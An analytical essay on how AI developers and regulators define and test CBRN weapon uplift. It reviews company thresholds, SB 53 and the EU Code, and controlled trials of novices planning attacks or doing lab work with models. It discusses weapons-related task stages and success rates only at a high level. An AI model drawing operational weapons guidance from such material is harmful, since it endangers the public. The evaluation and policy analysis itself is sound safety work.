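A reference scenario is a defined attack story that a company uses to judge whether a model gives uplift. Scenarios could answer much of the criticism of a single CBRN category, because each one can have its own attacker, material, bottleneck and likely harm. For example, evaluators could judge nuclear advice in one scenario where a group has no fissile material and in another where it has some. A score on a nuclear physics test could not capture that difference.

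The focus on expected harm also helps, because Google could recognise that nuclear uplift is usually tiny while still giving weight to the enormous damage a bomb would do. One threshold can therefore work for all four domains if it is based on good scenarios.

Google's framework doesn't describe its scenarios, so outsiders don't know whether every domain has one, what the attackers are assumed to have, or which step Google considers hardest. They also don't know whether Google updates a scenario when the bottleneck changes. If Google changed a scenario between two models, the second model could appear safer even if it had the same abilities as the first.

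The wording also leaves unclear whether Google adds the results from different scenarios together or judges each scenario separately. These methods could lead to opposite decisions. If a model adds a little expected harm in each of ten scenarios, the total might be severe even though no single scenario reaches that level.

Google also leaves the scale of harm vague. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a member of GovAI's team, points out that the tracked and critical CBRN levels differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google doesn't clearly distinguish. A radiological attack that killed few people but closed part of a city seems to fit the tracked level, but nobody outside Google can tell whether it does without a definition.

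Google also leaves out well-resourced states by referring only to attackers with low and medium resources, although such states are the most able to obtain nuclear material. This choice makes sense for a company worried about ordinary chatbot users. But it means that a CBRN rule can include "nuclear" without necessarily covering the kind of state programme that worries Allison and Herzog.

Google has a legitimate reason not to publish full scenarios, since a realistic one might help an attacker plan. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic similarly kept its list of specific CBRN capabilities confidential but planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Google could publish a safe summary that gave only the domain, the attacker's general resources, the assumed bottleneck and the scale of harm, and let independent reviewers see the rest. Google says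 it involves external experts "as needed", which the GovAI critique describes as too vague.

Amazon's February 2025 framework also has a single CBRN threshold, but gives no reference scenarios. A model meets the threshold if its expert-level instruction would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Taken literally, the nuclear part may be impossible to meet, because instruction can't supply fissile material. A model could be very useful to a group that already had the material and still not meet the threshold, which refers to non-experts in general.

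### The legal definitions

California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing "a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon". The risk must be foreseeable and material, and must involve a single incident in which the model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

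This threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's voluntary policy, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The difference matters most for radiological weapons. An attack that killed nobody but contaminated valuable buildings might exceed California's threshold for property damage and fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI can therefore have a legal duty to consider a radiological risk that its own policy treats as a subject for research.

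"Expert-level assistance" could also mean different things in different domains. An expert's advice might be what a biology student lacks, but of little use to someone who wants a nuclear weapon and has no fissile material. The law partly deals with this by requiring a material risk of serious harm, so a model doesn't meet the definition just by answering difficult nuclear questions well.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which helps developers show that they comply with the EU AI Act, lists "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" as one of four specified systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definition covers "attacks or accidents" and includes the acquisition and use of both weapons and materials, which is broad enough to cover the main obstacle in every domain. OpenAI's legal framework closely follows this definition, but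 Amazon's threshold covers only deliberate production and deployment.

A broad category suits legislation better than it suits a company's tests. Lawmakers can't easily amend a statute every time a new model appears or a barrier weakens. If SB 53 covered only chemical and biological weapons, a developer might have no duty under it to consider nuclear risks, even after a serious loss of fissile material. The broad wording covers such a change without requiring the same test for each weapon.

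The disadvantage is that naming all four domains can be mostly a formality. OpenAI's framework for SB 53 and the EU Code has a CBRN category, but its risk tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI evidently believes this meets its obligations, and it at least explains the difference. Company frameworks would be more informative if the law required companies to state which domains have thresholds, how they chose them and what would make them reconsider the rest. The law wouldn't have to set the thresholds.

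### Chemical and biological weapons still share thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have separated the nuclear domain, where material is the main barrier, from the chemical and biological domains, where knowledge and skill matter more. This is an improvement if the aim is to measure what a chatbot adds. Keeping chemical and biological weapons together is also practical because both involve laboratory work and materials with legitimate uses, the chemical and biological weapons treaties both cover toxins, and one classifier can screen requests about either type.

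The shared threshold still combines different obstacles, since precursor controls hinder chemical plots and a lack of skill has usually hindered biological ones. So evidence that a model can give someone the missing biology skills doesn't show that the person could get the materials for a nerve agent. A model that is excellent at chemistry may also be mediocre at biology.

OpenAI's method makes this problem more serious. OpenAI builds safeguards against both chemical and biological weapons, but it prioritises biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category because biological threats could do more harm. Greater severity is a sensible reason to run biological tests first, but it doesn't make them a good measure of chemical ability. OpenAI could apply the safeguards too late if a model became dangerous in chemistry first, and chemists might face restrictions their field did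 not yet require if it became dangerous in biology first.

The second mistake is usually less harmful than the first. Predicting chemical results from biological ones also matters less once a company has decided that the biological results justify safeguards for both, as OpenAI has done with some models as a precaution. The main drawback is then that the classifier blocks legitimate chemists' requests. Separate chemical tests would still help OpenAI decide how strict that classifier needs to be.

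Chemical weapons fit the higher thresholds especially badly. OpenAI's example for its Critical level is a new biological agent of the most dangerous class, and its other criterion for that level mentions only biological threats. Anthropic's threshold requires potential consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, which killed millions of people. A chemical weapon doesn't spread from person to person, so even a very deadly new one would be unlikely to do that much harm.

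This leaves a gap between Anthropic's two thresholds. CB-1 concerns help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and its title refers to "non-novel" weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons but requires harm on the scale of a pandemic. A model that helped a team of trained chemists develop a new poison capable of killing thousands might not clearly meet either definition. Anthropic could close the gap by adding a separate chemical threshold with its own level of harm, without changing the biological one.

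## A controlled study of attack planning in all four domains

Most controlled trials of AI help with weapons have covered only biology. In July 2026 researchers from Amazon and the risk assessor Nemesys Insights published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a trial that covered all four domains. They asked 527 novices to write attack plans, some with an AI model and some without, and had experts grade the results. They confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons.

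The trial separately tested each part of Amazon's definition of its CBRN threshold: expert-level instruction, practical technical guidance, material uplift over public tools, and reliability. A model had to pass all four tests in a domain to count as crossing the threshold there.

### Participants and graders

Recruiters invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered. Each accepted participant planned for a single domain that matched their background. Chemical, biological and radiological participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have a degree in the subject. The nuclear group had no minimum because the researchers thought introductory physics would help little with the task.

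The researchers excluded people with more training because they assumed such people could plan an attack unaided. The history of weapons programmes makes that doubtful, and the trial provides no evidence about experts in adjacent fields, such as Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist.

Each domain had three groups of between 35 and 49 people:

- The control group planned for one day with an ordinary search engine.
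- The model group planned for one day with the AI model.
- The crossover group planned without the model on the first day, then revised their plans with it on the second.

The researchers tried to balance the groups by experience with language models. This was sensible, because Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and heard that results depend heavily on how well participants can use AI. The Amazon paper calls its trial randomised, but its description of group assignment mentions only this balancing. If assignment wasn't random, the groups could have differed in other ways, such as motivation.

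The 67 graders included technical experts, who judged the science, and operational experts, who judged matters such as whether the police would stop the plot. At least two experts of each kind graded every plan, and another joined if their scores were far apart. The graders didn't know which plans were model-assisted, and staff removed any remarks that would have revealed it. Participants did know whether they had a chatbot, and Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that people's expectations of AI can affect their performance. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from confidence or effort.

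Graders scored each stage of a plan for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and estimated that stage's chance of success, assuming the earlier stages had worked. They then estimated the chance that the whole plan would succeed.

### The rule for material uplift

The researchers measured two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the improvement when people use a model to make a plan from scratch. The researchers measured it by comparing the model group's plans with all the first-day plans written without the model. Revisionist uplift is the improvement when people use a model to revise a plan they already have. The researchers measured it by comparing each crossover participant's revised plan with the same person's first draft.

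An improvement had to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that a difference this large would appear less than 5 per cent of the time if the model had no effect. But a trial that checks 20 measures at this level would produce, on average, about one false alarm. The researchers therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, so each of 20 comparisons would have to reach 0.25 per cent.

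The improvement also had to be at least 10 per cent of the measure's full scale, which is an absolute threshold rather than a relative one. If graders estimated the chance of success from 0 to 100 per cent, for example, a rise from 15 to 25 per cent would be just enough.

The researchers counted the model as providing material uplift in a domain if at least one measure met both requirements, for plans made from scratch and for revised plans. Because that measure could cover a single stage, a model could meet this standard by helping with a step that wasn't the bottleneck. A separate reliability test partly corrects for this by assessing whole plans. The researchers averaged the chances of success that technical experts gave the model-assisted plans, did the same for operational experts, and compared the lower average with a threshold based on past attempts.

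### Results by domain

| Domain | Plans made or revised with the model | Expert-level instruction | Material uplift | Estimated chance of delivery (threshold) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

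For the nuclear domain, "delivery" means obtaining and moving the material. Only the radiological domain passed every test. Biology was the least worrying, and the chemical results were mixed. The model improved revised chemical plans on operational measures, but not by enough to pass, and did not improve them technically.

The historical record couldn't show whether AI advice would help much with a radiological plot. This trial suggests it can, at least with written plans, which weakens one argument for leaving radiological weapons out of company thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic could still reasonably give the domain a low priority, because a radiological attack would probably kill few people.

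The three negative results are less informative than the positive one. By a rough calculation, a comparison of 45 people with 90 would detect a real difference of half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) about four times in five. If the correction covered 30 comparisons, the difference would have to be about 0.7 of a standard deviation to be detected as often, so the trial could easily have missed smaller gains. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, researchers should make clear what their uplift experiments are large enough to show, but the Amazon paper includes no such calculation.

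The study could also have underestimated uplift because the control group used a search engine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that web pages increasingly contain AI-written text. Either could have helped the control group and so reduced the measured advantage of having the model.

### Why expert-level instruction did not mean uplift

Experts rated the model's instruction on a four-point scale. The third point meant the instruction was as good as that of someone with a relevant doctorate and experience explaining technical subjects to beginners. A domain passed if at least 10 per cent of its ratings reached that level, and all four passed easily.

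This test has no control group, so it measures how good the model's help was, not how much that help added to what people could do with a search engine.

The model's instruction reached expert level about equally often in the chemical and radiological domains, 69 and 68 per cent of the time, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The trial can't establish why. The chemical participants may have found enough information on the web, failed to make good use of the advice, or faced other obstacles that advice couldn't remove.

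Another test checked whether the model gave any practical technical instruction. A conversation passed if at least one answer contained both a word typical of instructions and a scientific or technical term. In each domain, 96 to 98 per cent of conversations passed. This standard was too easy to meet for the test to show where the model was most dangerous. The researchers concluded that expert-level instruction is "a baseline capability, not a differentiator".

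### Making plans and revising them

The average estimates for model-assisted plans depend on whether people made the plan from scratch or revised it. The figures below are the experts' estimates of the chance of delivery.

| Domain | Technical experts: from scratch | Technical experts: revised | Operational experts: from scratch | Operational experts: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 12% | 11% | 17% | 28% |
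| Biological | 7% | 7% | 21% | 29% |
| Radiological | 28% | 17% | 21% | 28% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 9% | 14% | 14% |

Operational experts preferred the revised plans in three domains, while technical experts generally saw little difference or preferred the plans made from scratch. In at least one domain, which the paper doesn't name, operational and technical uplift changed in opposite directions, and both changes were statistically significant. Measuring only one could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

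The revised plans also benefited from extra time. The crossover group worked for six hours on the first day and four on the second, so its final plans reflect ten hours of work, compared with six for everyone else. People often improve a draft when they return to it the next day, and because no group revised its plans without the model, the trial can't separate that improvement from the model's help. A group that revised with only a search engine would have solved this problem. The comparison of plans made from scratch is more trustworthy, because both sides had the same amount of time.

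This matters for the radiological result, which had to pass both comparisons under the rule and, according to the paper's summary table, did. But the only significant uplift described in the written results is generative uplift on technical measures, and the recommendations propose investigating only generative uplift. The text doesn't name a measure that passed both comparisons, so readers have to look for one in a colour-coded chart.

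The averages don't settle whether the model helped people revise radiological plans. Technical experts gave the revised plans a 17 per cent chance of delivery, compared with 28 per cent for plans made from scratch with the model. But the rule for revisionist uplift compares revised plans with the same people's first drafts, which may have been even worse. The evidence that the model helped people make radiological plans is therefore clearer than the evidence that it helped people revise them.

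Whether a safety test should require both kinds of help is also debatable. Requiring both reduces false alarms, but a real attacker needs only one. A model that greatly helped only people who already had a plan would not meet this definition of material uplift.

### Differences that may come from the design

The trial's results differed by domain, which is its most important finding for a shared CBRN threshold. But the four domains also had different participants, tasks and standards, so the weapons may not explain all of the difference.

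The nuclear task differed most. Participants planned how to acquire fissile material and move it across a border, but not how to build or use a bomb. This scope was reasonable because material is the main barrier for a non-state group. But the result does not show how much the model would help a group that already had material, or a state that could make its own. It also does not test Amazon's threshold as written, which refers to producing and deploying a weapon.

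The nuclear participants could also assume a much larger budget than the others. Because the domains differed in budget, entry requirements and goals, a lower nuclear score can't show that the model contains less information about nuclear weapons than about radiological ones.

The goal in each of the other three tasks was at least 100 casualties, but the definition of a casualty varied. It meant a serious infection in the biological task and exposure to dangerous radiation in the radiological task, where some of those exposed might never become seriously ill. A hundred casualties is also far fewer than a pandemic would cause.

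The researchers chose only one weapon in advance for each task, so a different chemical or disease might have produced a different result. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees likewise said that, in uplift studies generally, finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

The graders may also have contributed to the differences. Operational experts generally worked across several domains, and their average estimates for chemical, biological and radiological plans were almost the same, at 23, 25 and 25 per cent. The technical experts' averages were 11, 7 and 23 per cent, but a separate panel graded each of these domains, so the radiological plans may have been better or their graders more generous. Generous grading alone wouldn't create uplift, though, because the same panel also graded the plans made without the model.

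The thresholds for reliability differed even more. The researchers took them largely from the POICN database, which Gary Ackerman, one of the Nemesys authors, had helped introduce. Of 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, 214 led to its use, so the threshold for chemical delivery was 55 per cent. Only 3 of 42 radiological plots led to use, which gave a threshold of 7 per cent. One more radiological attack would have raised it to almost 10 per cent.

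As a result, the domain with the fewest past attacks had the easiest test. If the researchers had applied the radiological thresholds to every domain, the chemical and nuclear plans would also have passed and the biological plans would have been borderline. No domain would have passed if they had used the chemical threshold for delivery throughout. Amazon's policy refers to "reliably" deploying a weapon, and a 23 per cent chance of delivery is also a weak basis for saying that a model lets someone do that.

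The nuclear threshold is a success rate of about 17 per cent, based on 23 known cases in which thieves or insiders took high-risk nuclear material. The authorities recovered the material in 19 of them. The threshold may be too high, because in all of these cases someone had already obtained the material, while the participants had to plan that step too. Undiscovered thefts would make the threshold too low.

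These thresholds don't affect the finding of material uplift, because the 10 per cent rule was the same in every domain. But the finding is limited as a comparison between domains, because the paper reports no direct test of whether uplift was greater for radiological weapons than for the others. If the model raised scores by 11 points in one domain and 9 in another, only the first would pass the rule, though the difference could easily be chance.

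*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, recommends planning for enough participants to compare subgroups. It also recommends a stricter significance level, 0.5 per cent instead of 5, for new claims about the effects of AI. Nobody has tested whether following this standard improves research, but the advice on subgroups is ordinary statistical practice. The Amazon trial can fairly be read as finding uplift in one domain but not in the other three, which is weaker than showing that the domains differ.

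### Experts' estimates and real attacks

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the percentages are experts' guesses about what would happen if someone tried. Expert judgement is probably the best method available for assessing whole attacks, but some of these guesses are hard to reconcile with the historical record.

For chemical plans, the technical experts' average estimate was 11 per cent for both delivery and mass casualties. Taken literally, this implies that almost every attack that released the chemical would cause at least 100 casualties. In the POICN figures the researchers used, only 11 of the 214 chemical attacks, or about 5 per cent, caused that many. Many past attackers were less ambitious than the people in the exercise, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the experts overestimated the harm.

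The radiological estimates raise a similar doubt. Experts gave these plans an average 21 per cent chance of causing mass casualties, although none of the 42 plots in the historical data caused 100 casualties. If the experts overestimated every plan equally, the comparison between people with and without the model could still be sound, but the absolute numbers, and any conclusion about reliability based on them, would be less trustworthy.

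Written plans also can't test hands-on skill, which has been the main obstacle in biology. Graders could lower a plan's score if they thought a novice would fail in the laboratory, but they couldn't observe whether the model would help the novice learn. The low biology scores may mean that advice adds little when people lack laboratory skill, or that a written exercise doesn't measure the kind of help that matters.

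The participants were mostly volunteers recruited through universities and social media, and they had hours to plan, while a real attacker might have months. The researchers told graders not to penalise short descriptions if the participant could evidently have added more detail. This corrects for the limited time to write, but participants still had little time to learn. In a six-hour exercise, a model might help most by saving time, and that advantage could shrink for someone with months to search the web. It could also grow if the person used the extra time to ask better questions.

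### Safeguards, retesting and the overall verdict

The researchers report that Amazon responded to the radiological result before broader deployment. It added training examples aimed at the kinds of help that had caused the uplift, and updated the system that screens requests and answers. In follow-up tests with the same framework, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The recommendations for follow-up work covered the other domains too. Radiological uplift had high priority. Nuclear uplift had medium priority because the model had helped users reach expert-level plans in a calibration test. The chemical and biological items ranked lower. Amazon's assessors evidently didn't treat a lack of confirmed uplift as proof that a domain was safe.

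The paper gives no numbers for the retest, so readers can't tell how many people took part or how far the scores fell. Those numbers matter because the paper describes the original radiological result as only "slightly above" the threshold, and a result that close could fall below it in a second trial by chance, even if the model hadn't changed. Even a successful retest would show only that the safeguards worked for these participants, not that the model had lost the underlying ability or that the safeguards would stop someone determined to get round them.

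The paper doesn't name the model, but it was probably Nova 2.0 Lite. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (January 2026) described a Nemesys study of that model with the same pattern of results, though they reported nearly 800 participants. They said that Amazon had strengthened its filters and monitoring, but didn't mention a retest. A month earlier, Amazon had said in its technical report on the Nova 2 models that its assessments were continuing and that the models were below the CBRN threshold so far.

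Krishna and colleagues called the study "independent", which is too strong. Seven of the July paper's eleven authors worked at Amazon during the research, and the other four are from Nemesys. Amazon also wrote the threshold and decided whether to release the model. It still deserves credit for publishing an unfavourable result in one domain. The attack plans have to stay private, but Amazon could let outside reviewers check the grades and calculations without giving anyone useful information about weapons.

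The January report also concluded that the model was below the "overall CBRN threshold" despite the radiological uplift. It isn't clear what "overall" means. Amazon's policy refers to "a CBRN weapon", so one dangerous domain should be enough to cross the threshold, and the radiological domain passed every test under the July paper's rules. If Amazon combined the results for the four domains, the three reassuring results may have outweighed the worrying one. Publishing a separate decision for each domain would remove the ambiguity.

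## Laboratory trials of hands-on skill in biology

Researchers have to let novices try ordinary laboratory tasks under safe conditions to find out whether people who can write a plan with AI can also do the practical work, but few have done so. All the published hands-on studies are in biology, and all but one, a trial with 153 participants, involved ten people or fewer.

### From written plans to computer tasks

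The earliest controlled studies tested planning. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 36 people worked in small teams on attack plans. Some teams had one of two language models, and the others had only the internet. Experts' ratings of the plans showed no statistically significant difference. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other slightly higher. The models refused some requests, so the result reflected their safeguards as well as their knowledge.

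OpenAI ran a larger planning study the same year, in which 50 experts and 50 students used GPT-4 or the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* summarises the result as mild uplift at most, and not statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models much weaker than today's.

Later models helped novices substantially on computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biosecurity-related biology problems. Participants in the AI condition could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Those in the comparison condition had the internet without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems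 and did no laboratory work.

AI raised the novices' average accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is about 3.5 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe it as 4.16 times the accuracy (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers with and without AI. The gain is large by either measure and unlikely to be due to chance.

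Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert score. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this doesn't mean that the novices had become experts. Both groups got most of one set wrong, with the novices using AI scoring 28 per cent and the experts 22 per cent.

The study also relied on only ten of its 57 participants to answer the questions in six of the eight sets. These ten switched between working with AI and without it. The other 47 worked on coding and longer design problems, and typically did one each.

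AI made no clear difference on one of the long design problems, where people scored 58 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the most important scientific paper for this problem, and they suspect that this removed the need to search for information, which may be where AI would have helped most. The evidence for this is weak, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

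The models alone often outperformed novices who used them. On one set, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, compared with 25 per cent for novices with AI. Testing a model alone can therefore overstate what a novice can do with it.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran by far the largest laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 153 participants each had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

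The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. The AI group had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, mostly of the same generation as those in Zhang and colleagues' study. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured what the models could do without them.

Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together represented part of the work of producing a virus. The laboratory was already equipped and stocked. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

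Before the trial began, the researchers had registered their main measure, which was completion of the three core tasks.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completed the task with the clearest difference | 68.8% | 55.3% | Not quite significant (p = 0.059) |
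| Completed the same task, among people who met the attendance rule | 79.7% | 62.5% | Significant (p = 0.025) |
| Estimated success on a typical task | 1.42 times as likely | Baseline | 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 |

The groups differed by one person on the main measure. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant when all participants were included. The significant result in the third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions and is one of many comparisons.

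The researchers estimated the 1.42-fold gain by combining results from all five tasks. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure. Their statistical model gave an 86 per cent probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind.

AI users also tended to get further before they stopped. They had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and on one task they succeeded about six days sooner on average. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a positive trend. A real group with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into a finished product or get stuck at the same later stages as the trial participants.

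The Frontier Model Forum, whose founding companies would benefit from a finding that their models are safe, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The registered plan and blind assessment also made it hard for a funder to influence the result.

### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar but much smaller earlier experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons research. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet. Everyone had up to two attempts at the same common three-day procedure.

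Three of the five AI users finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five people without AI. After the second attempt, four AI users and three people without AI had finished. A final check detected the intended product for only three of those AI users and two of those without AI.

Differences this small are very weak evidence about whether AI helped. If AI had no effect, the AI group would still do at least this much better on the final totals about half the time. Even a result of five against two would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the trial doesn't show how many people would have finished alone.

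Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and think researchers should focus on how AI helps people rather than on statistical significance. Their observations were more informative than their totals. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice distracted people and sometimes described controls that the equipment didn't have. The later model largely avoided this, but its long answers slowed people down.

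Anthropic also ran a laboratory test with eight people in 2025 and found no evidence of uplift. A test that small could easily miss a substantial effect.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a more worrying conclusion in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of its own tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI and the internet as with the internet alone. AISI also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help.

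The first finding is about the quality of written instructions, even though AISI tested them in a real laboratory. The second is compatible with Active Site's result, since a few novices in that study succeeded with AI and a few without it. Success with AI is evidence of uplift only if people do worse without it.

### Why a good answer may not help at the bench

Participants in the Active Site study and in Zhang and colleagues' study used similar models, so model differences probably don't explain why the gain was so much larger on the computer. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI can make biological information easier for non-experts to get, but their limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill remain significant barriers.

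A test question normally includes the facts needed to answer it, set out by an expert in the correct technical terms. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them. If the description is poor, even a model with extensive knowledge of biology may give bad advice, much as a good mechanic might when a caller describes a strange engine noise over the phone.

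Novices also have trouble recognising bad advice. A wrong answer loses a few marks in a test, but it can waste days in the laboratory because later work depends on it. Hong and colleagues suggest this difficulty as one reason why AI has helped trained researchers in other studies more than it helped the novices in their own study.

Text may also be a poor way to teach physical skills. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group's opinion of AI fell between the second and eighth weeks, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

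The participants may not have used the models well. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a model might have been able to identify a problem from one. But on the one task where the researchers could check, people who used AI more or uploaded more images weren't clearly more successful, so encouraging more use might not have changed much.

A later analysis of the same trial suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge, the kind of knowledge at issue in the historians' dispute, is only part of the explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio examined participants' laboratory notes and conversations with the models, and found that much of the models' advice was wrong.

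For one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had planned correctly before starting the practical work, but Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that only 29 had used a plan that could have succeeded. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate among those with a workable plan was about 41 per cent instead of 21 per cent, which is still less than half. The higher figure is an upper estimate because the people with bad plans might have failed at the practical work anyway.

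Another result from the trial doesn't fit a strong version of the tacit-knowledge argument. The researchers had expected one task to be especially hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the internet-only group completed it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue more generally that people rely too much on inexperience as a safeguard. The trial supports their claim for some skills, although few people completed all the core tasks.

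Whether novices were held back mainly by bad advice or by a lack of physical skill matters for forecasting. A better model could help immediately if the main problem was advice, but if it was skill, better models might not help much until someone finds a better way to teach it.

### What a null result leaves open

Hong and colleagues' trial did not detect an effect of AI on completing the core tasks, but it had only a modest chance of detecting one. The result is often summarised, less precisely, as "AI didn't help".

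The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet-only group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent for the two groups. Only about 5 to 7 per cent of each group completed them. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

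Even so, a rough calculation from the result suggests that AI added no more than about seven percentage points to the chance of completing the core tasks. A 25-point gain, like the one in the absolute threshold described earlier, is therefore very unlikely for these people, tasks and models. But the trial can't rule out a gain of seven points, which would roughly double the number of people who succeed, given the starting rate of 6.6 per cent.

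The difficulty of the tasks affects what a trial can detect. At Los Alamos the procedure was easy enough that most people without AI eventually finished, which left little room for improvement. At Active Site the core tasks were so hard that almost nobody finished in either group. A more informative trial would use tasks that few people can do without AI but many could do with useful help. Such tasks are hard to find in advance, as Active Site's experience shows.

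A null result also applies only to the conditions of the trial. Some of Active Site's conditions made success easier than it would be for an attacker:

- The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials.
- Participants didn't have to hide what they were doing.
- They completed separate tasks, some of them simplified, and never had to combine them into one project.

Other conditions made the work harder. Participants couldn't study between sessions, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and they used ordinary chatbots rather than specialised laboratory software. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors concludes that researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

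According to the same account, the trial was valuable partly because it measured how novices perform without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results. That is reasonable after one surprising trial, as long as they would raise their estimates again if a trial of better models found a larger effect.

The results also provide little evidence about people with more training, because none of the published laboratory trials has tested experts or scientists from neighbouring fields. They might describe problems more clearly, recognise more bad advice and already have the necessary physical skills, so they could benefit more from the same model. They could also benefit less if they already know most of the information it would give them. METR calls for pilot studies of experts to start now, because experts are harder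 to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

### Newer models and slow trials

The models in these trials are now old. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than those the participants used. As of early December, no research group appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of these leading models.

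Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes that misled participants in 2025 and cope better with badly written questions. Both changes should help novices in a new trial. But the study tested only the models' answers, and nobody has shown that novices who receive the better answers complete more of the laboratory work.

Other recent tests are also done on a computer. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real research projects and asked what the scientists should do next. The best two, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. A one-sentence hint often showed that an agent had the relevant knowledge but hadn't applied it. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't, which is another reason to include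 both in future trials.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a test of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. These tasks are closer to daily laboratory work than exam questions are, though someone else has already done the experiments. GPT-6 Astra improved on an earlier OpenAI model but still had weaknesses.

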